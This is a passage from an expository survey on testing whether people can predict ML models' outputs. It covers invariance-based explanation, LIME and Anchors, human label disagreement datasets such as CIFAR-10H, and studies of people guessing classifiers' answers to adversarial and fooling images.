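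The zoologist predicted the fish model's output from her knowledge of fish, but her answer did not explain that output. As in the barometer case, the two had a common cause, which here was the photograph. A chatbot that picks its words at random can produce a case like paresis. Suppose it gives away an address only when a user claims to be a police officer, and then only 25 times in 100. The claim helps to explain each leak, yet the best single prediction is still that the chatbot will refuse. A tester who scores only predictions of single answers would count this explanation as useless, although it predicts the rate of leaks well.

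### Explanations that hold for a range of changes

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, gives a way to show that a barometer reading does not explain a storm. He proposes setting the barometer's dial to high or low at random and nailing it in place. Storms would then no longer follow the reading. In his account, an explanation describes a relationship that continues to hold when someone changes one of the things it relates, so people can use it to work out what would have happened if that thing had been different.

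Woodward calls the range of changes under which a relationship holds its domain of invariance. He says that a generalisation can explain events inside its domain even if it has exceptions outside. For example, the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature. It explains why the pressure in a sealed rigid container rises on heating, although real gases depart from the law at very high pressures.

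Woodward also shows why a tester must choose the changes carefully. Suppose all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. This would still have been true if Mars had been somewhere else or the weather in Paris had been different, but it would have been false if someone had put a penny in the pocket, since the penny would not have become a dime. Similarly, a tester could learn less about the fish model from replacing the background of an angler's photograph a thousand times than from one photograph of a hand holding a mug. A good description of a domain therefore specifies which features of the input may change, and how far.

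Explanations can also lead to predictions that nobody had thought of making. In a passage from Galileo that Hempel quotes, gunners know from experience that a cannon shoots farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. Galileo's theory explains this, and it also implies that shots at equal angles above and below 45 degrees, such as 40 and 50, travel equally far, which Galileo thought perhaps nobody had ever observed. The gunners could have named the best elevation from experience alone, so a question about 40 and 50 degrees would have been a better test of whether they understood why it was best. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, similarly suggests treating explanation as a tool for generating new predictions, though she does not want to revive Hempel's thesis.

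### Predicting outputs without understanding the model

Demanding predictions everywhere can reduce understanding. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) describes models of how cells in the visual system respond to light. Early models added up the light in the parts of a cell's field of view that excite it and allowed for the parts that inhibit it. A scientist could see without calculating that more light in an exciting part would produce a stronger response. These models did fairly well on dots and bars of light in the laboratory but failed on natural images. Neural networks later predicted responses to natural images much better, and one trained on responses to visual noise also made fairly good predictions for natural scenes. But the scientists could not state the relationship the network had learned.

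Chirimuuta concludes that such models trade understanding for accuracy, and she expects the trade-off to persist even if people get better at analysing the networks. She limits the claim to models of what neurons compute. She cites the philosophers de Regt and Dieks, who argue that an oracle that predicted every observation perfectly would not be a scientific theory, because nobody could grasp how it reached its predictions. On de Regt's account, a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation.

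If a test requires only correct outputs on all inputs, the easiest way to pass may be to train a second neural network to imitate the first. People would then have two networks they do not understand. By contrast, scientists understood the early vision models and could say roughly on which inputs the models worked.

Geiger (2024), in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, wants to know which algorithm a network carries out, and says that predicting and controlling models is not the core of mechanistic interpretability. His example is a network that adds three numbers. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. A researcher suspects that it starts by adding the first two numbers and stores the sum, 3, in a particular place. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, copies the stored value, which should be 9, and replaces the 3 in the first run with it. If the suspicion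 is right, the output should change from 6 to 12.

Predicting outputs alone could never test this idea, because a network that starts by adding the last two numbers gives the same answers as one that starts with the first two. Someone could predict every output and still be wrong about the algorithm. A swap with Geiger's numbers would not reveal the mistake either. In this network, the researcher would replace 2 + 3 = 5 with 5 + 6 = 11, and the output would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. If the second run used 4, 5 and 7, the hypothesised algorithm would still give 12, but this network would give 13. Geiger says that the evidence comes from many such swaps together.

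His method still relies on predicting what the network will do after someone alters its internal state, and it also needs a domain. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define an explanation's faithfulness as how closely its intermediate steps match the network's at each layer, but only for a chosen distribution of inputs. An explanation that matches a network's steps when the network adds small positive numbers may not match them when the numbers are negative.

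### LIME and Anchors

Two methods by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin formally limit where an explanation applies. LIME, from 2016, explains one output at a time. To explain a model's score for a film review, it makes many copies of the review with different words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula estimates the model's score by adding or subtracting an amount for each word present.

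LIME's formula describes the model near the original review but does not show how far from that review the description holds. Suppose the review says "the film is not bad" and the model calls it positive. Removing "not" would make the verdict negative, so LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A person who applied that weight to "the film is not good" would wrongly expect "not" to make that verdict more positive too. Kim doubts that fitting such formulas everywhere would solve the problem, since people struggle with long lists of decimal weights. A later section describes experiments that measure how much LIME helps human predictors in practice.

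Anchors, from 2018, replaces the formula with a rule that has an explicit condition, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model will call it positive". The condition *A* must be true of the original input *x*, and the model *f* must give the same output on nearly all other inputs *z* that meet it:

P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *A*(*z*) ) ≥ τ

The left side is the rule's precision, the share of its predictions that are right. The researcher sets the threshold τ, for example at 95 per cent. The rule's coverage is P(*A*(*z*)), the share of all inputs that meet the condition. Among the rules that are precise enough, the method looks for one with high coverage.

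A reader can check whether a new review contains both words, and if it does not, the rule makes no prediction. The review "not funny, just bad" meets the condition but will probably be an exception. Both percentages also depend on where the inputs come from. Anchors estimates precision on artificially altered inputs, so a rule that is right on 95 per cent of those may do worse on reviews that people write.

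### When the predictor may answer "cannot tell"

Explanations in ordinary language rarely come with an explicit condition, so the person predicting has to judge where they apply. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* includes this judgement in its test. If a model says eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a person should expect it to say penguins can fly too. The researchers exclude any question the person marks "cannot tell" from the score.

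The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old, on two tasks. In the first, the models answered yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. In the second, they chose which of two replies to an online post people preferred. Each model explained itself either before or after giving its answer. Language models then wrote new questions to which the explanation seemed relevant, ten per explanation in the first task and six in the second. People predicted the model's answers in the first task, and GPT-4 predicted them in the second. Precision was the share of predictions that matched the model's answers, not counting "cannot tell".

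| Task | GPT-3.5, explains first | GPT-3.5, explains afterwards | GPT-4, explains first | GPT-4, explains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing a reply | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Explaining first made no clear difference, although the researchers had expected it to help. In one surprising mistake, GPT-4 said that bacon sandwiches were hard to get in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, then said that pork belly was not hard to find there. People's ratings of how convincing an explanation was correlated moderately with each other (0.388) but hardly at all with the explanation's precision (0.012).

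The average of about 80 per cent on the yes-or-no questions is only slightly higher than the models' accuracy on the original questions, which was about 76 per cent. A person who knew all the right answers and ignored the explanations might therefore have predicted the models almost as well, though this comparison is rough because the new questions were different from the original ones. The gap was much wider when the task was choosing a reply, with 89 per cent precision against 67 per cent accuracy. The explanations did clearly influence the predictors. When the researchers made a model argue for an answer it had not chosen, precision on the yes-or-no questions fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

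The researchers also wanted to reward explanations that apply to varied questions. They defined generality as one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions that the explanation covers. If it covers three questions whose pairwise similarities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.3 and the generality is 0.7. The score depends heavily on the measure of similarity. One set of questions scored 0.73 when the researchers compared short runs of words, and 0.30 when they used a program that compares meanings. Generality had almost no correlation with precision, so explanations that applied to more varied questions were not noticeably more or less reliable.

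An explanation can have high generality but almost no coverage, for example if it applies to only three very different questions out of a million. Predictors could infer an answer to about 59 per cent of the yes-or-no questions that the two language models wrote. The models had tried to write questions that the explanations would answer, so this figure does not measure the explanations' coverage of ordinary questions.

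### Combining precision and coverage

Suppose a tester has 1,000 inputs. An explanation covers 300 of them, and a predictor who uses it is right on 285 of those. The explanation's precision is 285 / 300 = 95 per cent and its coverage is 300 / 1,000 = 30 per cent. If the predictor must also answer on the other 700 and gets 60 per cent of them right, that adds 420 correct predictions, and overall accuracy is (285 + 420) / 1,000 = 70.5 per cent.

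The three percentages describe the same explanation, and anyone who sees only one could easily misjudge it. For comparison, a broader explanation covers 900 inputs with a precision of 80 per cent, and the predictor again gets 60 per cent of the remaining inputs right.

| | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | 90% |
| Precision | 95% | 80% |
| Right predictions inside the domain | 285 | 720 |
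| Wrong predictions inside the domain | 15 | 180 |
| Overall accuracy | 70.5% | 78% |

The broad explanation has the higher overall accuracy, but a user who can stay inside the narrow one's domain may still prefer the narrow one. If a right prediction gains one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, the narrow explanation scores 285 − 15*c* and the broad one scores 720 − 180*c*. The narrow one is better when *c* is greater than about 2.6. Someone using the predictions to choose films could tolerate the broad explanation's errors, but someone using them to approve medical treatment probably could not.

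None of these figures shows how much the explanation helped. If the predictor would have been right 60 per cent of the time without it, both inside and outside the domain, the narrow explanation added 105 correct predictions, or 10.5 percentage points. But if its 300 inputs were easy and the predictor would have got 90 per cent of them right anyway, the explanation added only 15, or 1.5 points. The tester therefore has to measure the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, both inside the domain and overall.

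### Stating the domain before the test

A predictor who chooses the domain after seeing the results can get any precision they like. Someone who guesses on 1,000 inputs and is right on 600 could pick 300 of the correct ones and report 100 per cent precision at 30 per cent coverage. For much the same reason, Geiger asks researchers to register their criteria for success in advance. For a limited claim, those criteria have to include the domain, the precision the predictor expects and the lowest coverage that would still be useful.

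People must also be able to tell from an input alone whether it belongs to the domain. They can do this for "photographs in which a hand is holding something", but applying "photographs on which the model relies on fingers" requires already knowing what the model does. "Normal photographs" allows the predictor to call every failure abnormal. To check a description, several people can sort the same inputs independently and compare their answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, an explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, and people disagreed about whether it implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought it showed that the model compares lifespans in general, while others noted that it did not mention turtles or sharks. The researchers dealt with this by telling people to ask whether the explanation logically implied an answer, but agreement was still only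 moderate.

Someone other than the predictor should choose the test inputs from across the whole domain. That study acknowledges that its language models probably missed many of the questions to which an explanation applied, and says that users and developers should decide which kinds of question matter to them. Even a well-chosen domain depends on assumptions about what will stay the same. Hempel notes that astronomers who predict the position of Mars must assume that no unexpected comet will hit it. For a language model, the equivalent assumption might be that the company will not update the model or change its standing instructions before the test.

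A testable claim about the fish model could be that, for colour photographs in which one hand is holding an object, the model will output "fish" at least 95 per cent of the time. The tester could collect 300 such photographs that the predictor has never seen. If the model outputs "fish" on 285 of them, the result matches the claim, though with a sample of that size the true rate could be about two and a half percentage points higher or lower. A photograph of a trout in a stream would be outside the stated domain. The domain does include photographs of a mittened hand holding an object, and the prediction would probably be wrong for those because the model detects fingers.

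## Handling inputs on which people disagree

The domain of the claim about hands includes a photograph of a hand holding a plastic toy fish. Suppose 60 people in 100 say the picture shows a fish and 40 say it does not. Both groups have read the picture correctly, but they understand the question differently. The invented model detects fingers, so it gives "fish" a probability of 99 per cent.

On an ambiguous input like this, "the model agrees with people" can mean several things. The model agrees in the sense that it gives the most common answer. It will also match a randomly chosen person about 60 per cent of the time. But its probabilities differ greatly from the shares of people who give each answer.

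Ambiguous inputs also make the easiest way of predicting a model, answering the question oneself, unreliable. When a photograph is clear, everyone gives the same answer, so anyone's answer can serve as the prediction. People disagree about the toy fish, so 60 of them would predict the model correctly and 40 would not, even though none of them knows more about the model than the others.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) gave people economic choices with no single right answer, such as how much risk to take for a higher reward. Participants made their own choices, then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individual predictions also followed the predictor's own choice, so cautious people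 expected a more cautious model. Everyone was predicting the same GPT-4o average, so predictions that varied with taste could not all be right. People with more experience of AI did not predict more accurately.

### Measuring disagreement

Developers have usually collected a few labels for each item, kept the most common one and treated the rest as mistakes. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that this assumes every item has a single true answer, when some have several plausible ones. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish this variation from errors such as clicking the wrong button. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot replies. People disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due to error alone.

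Researchers need many labels for each item to see this variation. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of such labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of photographs in ten categories, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Its images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, which suited the researchers because people rarely disagree about sharp pictures. They recruited 2,571 people online, each of whom sorted 200 images, and removed 14 who failed attention checks. This left 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image.

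The shares of people who give each answer to an input form its human label distribution, which for the toy fish is 60/40. A common way to compare it with a model's probabilities is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* is the human distribution and *q* is the model's, the tester first averages them to get a midpoint *m*. The divergence is then

½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For the toy fish, the midpoint is 79.5/20.5. The first sum is 0.14 and the second is 0.27, so the divergence is about 0.21.

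The table compares this model with two others. The last column uses the logarithmic penalty introduced earlier for probability forecasts, with each person's answer as an outcome.

| Model's probabilities for "fish" and "not a fish" | Same top answer as most people? | Divergence from people's 60/40 | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | yes | 0.21 | 1.85 |
| 60/40 | yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| 45/55 | no | 0.02 | 0.72 |

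A test that compares only top answers passes the first model and fails the third, although the third is much closer to people's views.

Scoring a model's confidence against the majority label also gives misleading results. Testers call a model calibrated if, for example, it is right on 60 per cent of the inputs for which its confidence is 60 per cent. Suppose a model reproduces people's 60/40 split exactly on a thousand such photographs. Its top answer matches the majority label every time, so it is scored as 100 per cent accurate with only 60 per cent confidence and looks badly underconfident. Only raising its confidence to 100 per cent would fix the score. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) conclude that the method is unsound on such inputs and propose comparing the model's probabilities with the distribution of human labels for each item.

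Even 51 labels give only a rough estimate of that distribution, since a share of 60 per cent could be off by about 13 percentage points either way. If people split 60/40 on an item, five labels would give the wrong majority nearly a third of the time. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each item. Its makers picked ambiguous items from tests of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

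### Whether models hesitate where people divide

If models were unsure about the same inputs as people, a tester could find ambiguous inputs without collecting all these labels. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, checked whether they are, using eight image classifiers from three families. They sorted the CIFAR-10H images by whether the raters all gave the same label and whether the models did.

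| | All eight models agreed | Models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| All raters agreed | 3,310 | 255 |
| Raters disagreed | 5,044 | 1,391 |

On 5,044 of the 10,000 images, the models were unanimous and people were not. But raters counted as disagreeing if even one of about 51 chose a different label. If every rater mislabelled a random 2 per cent of images, about 64 per cent of clear images would get at least one stray label (1 − 0.98<sup>51</sup>), which matches the share on which the raters disagreed. Random errors can't be the whole explanation, because the stray labels tended to fall in related categories, such as "dog" for a cat. Still, on most of the images, the raters were far from evenly split.

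The study's measure of spread, normalised entropy, confirms this. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the labels are spread evenly over all the categories, and it averaged 0.075 on CIFAR-10H. If two of 51 raters chose the same wrong label, it would be 0.07, while a 60/40 split would give 0.29. The 5,044 images therefore did not all seriously divide people. The models also got all but eight of these images right, so anyone who gave the correct label would have predicted the models' labels almost perfectly.

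Disagreement was greater on FER+, with an average entropy of 0.247. FER+ is a set of photographs of faces that up to ten raters sorted by emotion. The raters disagreed on 2,571 of the 3,572 test faces. All eight models agreed with one another on 1,195 of those faces, and they were wrong on 103 of these.

Singh and Pakrashi's counts show that disagreement among models is a weak sign of disagreement among people, although they conclude that a tester can learn nothing about ambiguity from unanimity among models. On CIFAR-10H, the models disagreed on 7 per cent of the images on which people were unanimous and 22 per cent of those on which people disagreed. On FER+, the figures were 19 and 54 per cent. A tester who relied on this sign would still miss 78 per cent of the CIFAR-10H images on which people disagreed. A single model's uncertainty was not much better. Its rank correlation with human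 disagreement was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+.

Human disagreement helps predict which inputs a model will get wrong. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared people with 13 classifiers on CIFAR-10 images. The classifiers made more mistakes on images that people disagreed about or took longer to label. But they tended to make the same mistakes as one another, and different ones from people, so someone trying to predict a classifier's mistakes may learn more from another classifier than from their own judgement.

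The models' confidence comes partly from how developers train them. A model trained only on the label "cat" for a blurred picture never learns that some people saw a dog. Peterson and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the full distribution of people's labels for each image. One network's average penalty on new images, when scored against people's labels, fell from 0.54 to 0.34. Training it on the average distribution for each category reduced the penalty only to 0.42, so the network trained on each image's distribution had learned something about which particular images were ambiguous. Across eight networks, accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent, and the networks became much less confident when they were wrong.

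### Where people and classifiers change their answer

Label counts show that people and models differ on ambiguous images, but not where each draws the line between two categories. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, looked for that line using images that blend two animals. An image generator converts a prompt into a list of numbers before drawing. The researchers mixed the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30 to 70 per cent rabbit. They also varied how closely the generator followed the mixture, producing 300 images in total.

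Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and had to choose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight classifiers processed the same images. To make the results comparable, the researchers ignored the classifiers' probabilities for every category except "duck" and "rabbit", and used those two to draw answers at random, as if each classifier were 19 participants. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the answers and noted the mixture at which "rabbit" reached 50 per cent. These are the results for people and three of the classifiers at one of the middle settings of the generator.

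| | Share of rabbit at the switch | Rise in "rabbit" answers per extra percentage point of rabbit, at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.0% | 6.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 45.5% | 8.5 points |
| ResNet-50 | 41.9% | 7.9 points |
| MobileNetV3-L | 40.2% | 8.3 points |

All eight classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier than people did, at every setting of the generator, and most switched more sharply. Curves drawn from the values in the table imply that, for an image with 44 per cent rabbit, people would answer "rabbit" only about a quarter of the time and MobileNet more than three-quarters of the time. Most people who predicted MobileNet's answer to such an image by saying what they saw would be wrong, but someone who knew its switching point would usually be right, even about pictures that looked like ducks to them.

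A second experiment with elephants and rabbits gave similar but smaller differences, except that AlexNet, the oldest classifier, leaned towards "elephant". The researchers do not know whether the differences come from the classifiers' training or from peculiarities of the generated images. Mixing the numbers in equal parts does not necessarily produce a picture that is half duck, so an earlier switch does not show that the classifiers are wrong.

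### How the raters and the question affect ambiguity

Ambiguity depends on more than the picture. In CATS4ML, a public challenge in 2021, ten participants searched a large photograph collection for images they thought a classifier had labelled wrongly. They submitted 10,668 distinct image-label pairs, with labels such as "bird", "muffin" or "nurse". *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) describes what happened when raters in the United States, India and Canada checked these pairs.

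The researchers called a pair clear if at least 66 per cent of the ratings were "yes" or at least 66 per cent were "no". Of the pairs, 4,300 were a clear yes, 2,264 were a clear no and 4,104, or 38.5 per cent, were ambiguous. A pair could be ambiguous because raters gave opposite answers or because many were unsure. Some pictures, such as one of a festive meal that might have been a Thanksgiving dinner, lacked the information needed to decide. More than half of the pairs labelled "bird" were ambiguous. Participants had picked the images because they looked difficult, so ordinary photographs would probably produce far less disagreement.

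Raters' answers varied with where they lived and how the question was worded. For one image, 92 per cent of American raters accepted the label "bird", while 86 per cent of Indian raters were unsure. To test the wording, one group was asked whether the label fitted the image, and another whether a machine's classification of it was correct. Of the roughly 8,300 image-label pairs that both groups rated, 35.8 per cent changed category between the two questions. Of these, only 15 switched between a clear yes and a clear no, and the rest moved into or out of the ambiguous group. A description of an ambiguous input therefore has to include who answered and what they were asked.

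Parrish and colleagues counted the mistakes of six Google classifiers on the clear pairs only. All six classifiers were wrong on 710 of these pairs. The ambiguous pairs had no agreed answer, so the researchers could not count mistakes on them.

### Ambiguous language

Written instructions can settle some disagreements. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) followed the same instructions as 13 language models and 165 online workers on 14 classification tasks from published political science. Agreement among the three researchers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.87 on recognising negative campaigning but −0.02 on recognising emotive rhetoric.

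To test the language models, the researchers set aside one of their own three answers for each text and called the text clear if the other two matched and ambiguous if they did not. In the seven tasks with better human agreement, the models matched the answer set aside on about 89 per cent of clear texts and 66 per cent of ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed more with one another when the three people were split, with the average disagreement measure rising from 0.075 to 0.250. For comparison, the measure would be 0.26 if two of 13 models differed from the rest.

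Disagreement among models thus looks like a better warning of ambiguity here than it did for images, but this is partly because ambiguity is defined differently. Here an input is ambiguous if three people are split on it, so at least a third of them must dissent, whereas on CIFAR-10H an image counted as ambiguous if even one rater in 51 dissented.

For one task, the three researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among them rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with them more. Two small older models did worse with the longer instructions. The researchers were applying rules they had written themselves, so the improvement might be smaller for other people. Even so, a tester should try rewriting the question before concluding that an item is ambiguous.

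A language model can give the most common answer without reproducing how much people disagree. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four language models 40 times each which of 28 emotions a Reddit comment expressed. Across 2,000 comments, the average divergence between the models' answers and people's labels was 0.45 to 0.59. The models' answers varied slightly more on comments that people disagreed about, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.24. A much smaller model trained on labelled comments of this kind did better, with a divergence of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.47.

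Each comment had only three to five human labels, so some of the divergence is noise, and even a perfect model would not have scored zero. Inoshita and colleagues also warn that asking one model repeatedly is not like asking many people. People's answers differ because of their backgrounds and how they read a comment, while a model's repeated answers differ because it picks its words at random.

### Choosing how to score ambiguous items

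A tester who knows which items are ambiguous can exclude them, compare distributions on them or report them separately.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest in which attackers try to fool image classifiers that must tell birds from bicycles. The organisers exclude any image unless all the human judges call it an obvious bird or all call it an obvious bicycle. A classifier may abstain, but it loses if it answers "bird" when every judge says "bicycle", or the reverse. To stop classifiers from abstaining on everything, the organisers require correct answers on 80 per cent of a set of ordinary images.

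This rule prevents arguments about what counts as a mistake, which matters when there is prize money. But it gives no information about how a classifier treats the excluded images, and Brown and colleagues accept that a classifier may be able to avoid all confident mistakes only on unambiguous tasks. Unanimity is also harder to reach with more judges. If each judge independently mislabels 2 per cent of clear images, three judges will agree on 94 per cent of them, and 51 judges on only 36 per cent.

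Excluding disputed items has another drawback in a prediction test, because it leaves those on which people can most easily predict a good model by answering the question themselves. The test would lose the toy fish, which could help distinguish someone who knows that the model detects fingers from someone who only knows about fish.

A tester who compares distributions can keep these items, but must be clear about which distributions to compare. The distance between people's answers and the model's probabilities measures how much the model resembles people. A prediction test instead compares the predictor's forecast with the model's probabilities. For the toy fish, a predictor who expects the model to be as divided as people and forecasts 60/40 gets an average penalty of 0.51. A predictor who forecasts 99/1 gets 0.06, even though 99/1 describes people's opinions poorly.

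A distribution can also hide why people disagree. If half of all raters accept a label, raters in every country may be evenly split, or everyone in one country may accept it and everyone in another reject it. In the second case, a model that gives each answer a probability of one half would match the overall distribution but not the distribution in either country. Treating every label as a sincere opinion also means counting raters' mistakes as opinions.

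Making raters choose one answer also hides whether they find both reasonable. A 60/40 split may come from two groups that firmly disagree or from a hundred people who would accept either answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. They tested five commercial language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The usual method, which compares each judge with a single human label, selected a judge that performed 34 per cent worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

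The tester can instead report clear and ambiguous items separately. Suppose a model agrees with people on 760 of 800 clear photographs, and another 200 are ambiguous. The tester can report 95 per cent agreement on the clear photographs and describe the model's answers on the ambiguous ones without calling any of them wrong. If someone needs an overall figure, the tester can give a range, as Nakamura and colleagues do for averages of text labels. Counting all 200 ambiguous photographs as disagreements gives 76 per cent, and counting them as agreements gives 96 per cent.

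The division into clear and ambiguous items depends on a cut-off, though. Under the CATS4ML rule, an item with 67 per cent "yes" is clear and one with 65 per cent is ambiguous, although people disagree about both to almost the same degree. The range will be too narrow if the tester overlooks ambiguous items, and it may be too wide to be useful if there are many of them.

In a prediction test, it is usually best to report results separately for inputs on which people disagree. The model still produces an output for these inputs, such as the toy fish, so the tester can mark predictions right or wrong as usual. The pass mark for these inputs should be higher than the score people would get by using their own answers as predictions.

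### What a model should do when people disagree

When people disagree about an input, the output a well-behaved model should give is less obvious. The model could reproduce the distribution of human answers, give the majority's answer or indicate uncertainty.

Xu and colleagues want developers to preserve disagreement because it reflects the variety of human values, and a majority vote erases minority views. They suggest measuring how closely a model's answers follow the human distribution. But a model can reproduce a distribution by describing it or by picking answers at random in the same proportions. Suppose 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% think it is fine. If a model told 60 users that the joke was offensive and another 40 that it was fine, its answers would match the distribution, but no user would learn that people disagree. Telling all 100 users about the split would be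 more informative.

Following the majority makes sense when someone needs one decision and cannot act on a distribution of answers. It also satisfies more people. On a question that splits people 60/40, the majority's answer matches 60 per cent of them, while answers picked at random in those proportions match only 52 per cent on average. But the same minority may lose every time. Xu and colleagues propose measuring how much worse off such groups are than they would be with a model that suited them. They also point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and record the dissenting opinions.

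When a model outputs "unsure", a person can take over. Singh and Pakrashi worry about systems that decide automatically whenever a model is confident, because people might have wanted an expert to review some of those cases. But a model that is always unsure is useless, which is why the bird-and-bicycle contest limits abstention. "Unsure" can also be misleading, because a model may predict with confidence both that a picture shows a toy fish and that 60 per cent of people would call it a fish.

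The best response therefore depends on why people disagree. If a photograph does not show whether a meal is a Thanksgiving dinner, the model should say that it cannot tell. If people disagree about whether a joke is offensive, the model should describe the disagreement, and if it has to decide, it can follow the majority and record the objection. If most people are wrong, as with the seahorse in the earlier example, the model should instead give the correct answer, that it is a fish. People would find it harder to predict such a model from their own opinions, because they would also have to work out how the model would classify the disagreement.

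## Testing predictions on images built to fool or divide models

The zoologist predicted the invented fish model well without knowing anything about it. The more accurate a model is, the less a test on ordinary inputs can show about whether someone understands it. If a classifier is right on 95 per cent of photographs, someone who always gives the correct label predicts it 95 per cent of the time, and perfect understanding of the classifier adds only five percentage points. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, point out that accurate classifiers must mostly agree with one another on ordinary images, even if they work differently. Their example is a classifier that separates pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, which works because owners photograph pets with phones and photographers use professional cameras for wildlife. On such pictures,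 its answers would look the same as a person's.

People also tend to expect a classifier to decide as they would, as Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* gives the example of someone who predicts "barn" for a picture of a barn that the classifier labels "flagpole".

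Researchers can use two kinds of input to separate a model's answer from the right one. Adversarial inputs are built to make a model give an answer people would call wrong, and controversial stimuli are built to make two models give confident, conflicting answers.

### How attackers make adversarial images

Some adversarial images start as ordinary photographs. The attacker picks a wrong label and calculates, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the model's probability for that label. The attacker then changes the pixels accordingly and repeats both steps until the model outputs the wrong label. The picture may look almost the same to a person. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes a picture of an elephant that a model labels correctly before such changes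 and labels "clock" after them. Other attacks put a visible patch of noise in one corner of the image, or add a texture to a three-dimensional object so that the model mislabels it from several angles.

Fooling images start as random patterns. A program runs the model on a batch of them, keeps the ones with the highest probability for a chosen label, and makes altered copies of those for the next round. Altering individual pixels produces images that look like television static, while altering a formula that draws the whole picture produces regular shapes and repeated lines. An attacker who can inspect the model can also start from static and use the pixel calculation described above.

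Researchers can find adversarial images instead of building them. *When will AI misclassify?* (2023) used unaltered photographs that fool many classifiers. For example, a classifier might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial. Ordinary people could predict which photographs the classifiers would get wrong and which wrong label the classifiers would give.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict a classifier's answers to images built to fool it. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to "think like a machine" and guess its answers. In a later version, they simply showed a new group the pictures and asked "What is this?" Each experiment had 200 participants, except the last, which had 400.

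The table gives the answers that people could choose from. The two middle columns are Zhou and Firestone's main results. The last column is the average share of answers that matched the machine's, with the score expected from guessing in brackets. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated these averages from the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Images | Answers offered | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement |
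|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images with regular shapes | The machine's label and a random one from the set | 98% | 94% | 74% (50%) |
| The same 48 | The machine's first and second choices | 91% | 71% | 62% (50%) |
| The same 48 | All 48 labels | 88% | 79% | 10% (2%) |
| The same 48, with the question "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 90% | 81% | 10% (2%) |
| 8 fooling images like television static | All 8 images, to match to a given label | 81% | 100% | 29% (12.5%) |
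| 100 altered handwritten digits | The nine digits other than the original | 89% | 73% | 16% (11%) |
| 22 photographs with an altered corner | The machine's label and a random one from the set | 87% | 100% | 73% (50%) |
| 106 objects with a misleading texture | The machine's label and a random one from the set | 83% | 78% | 60% (50%) |

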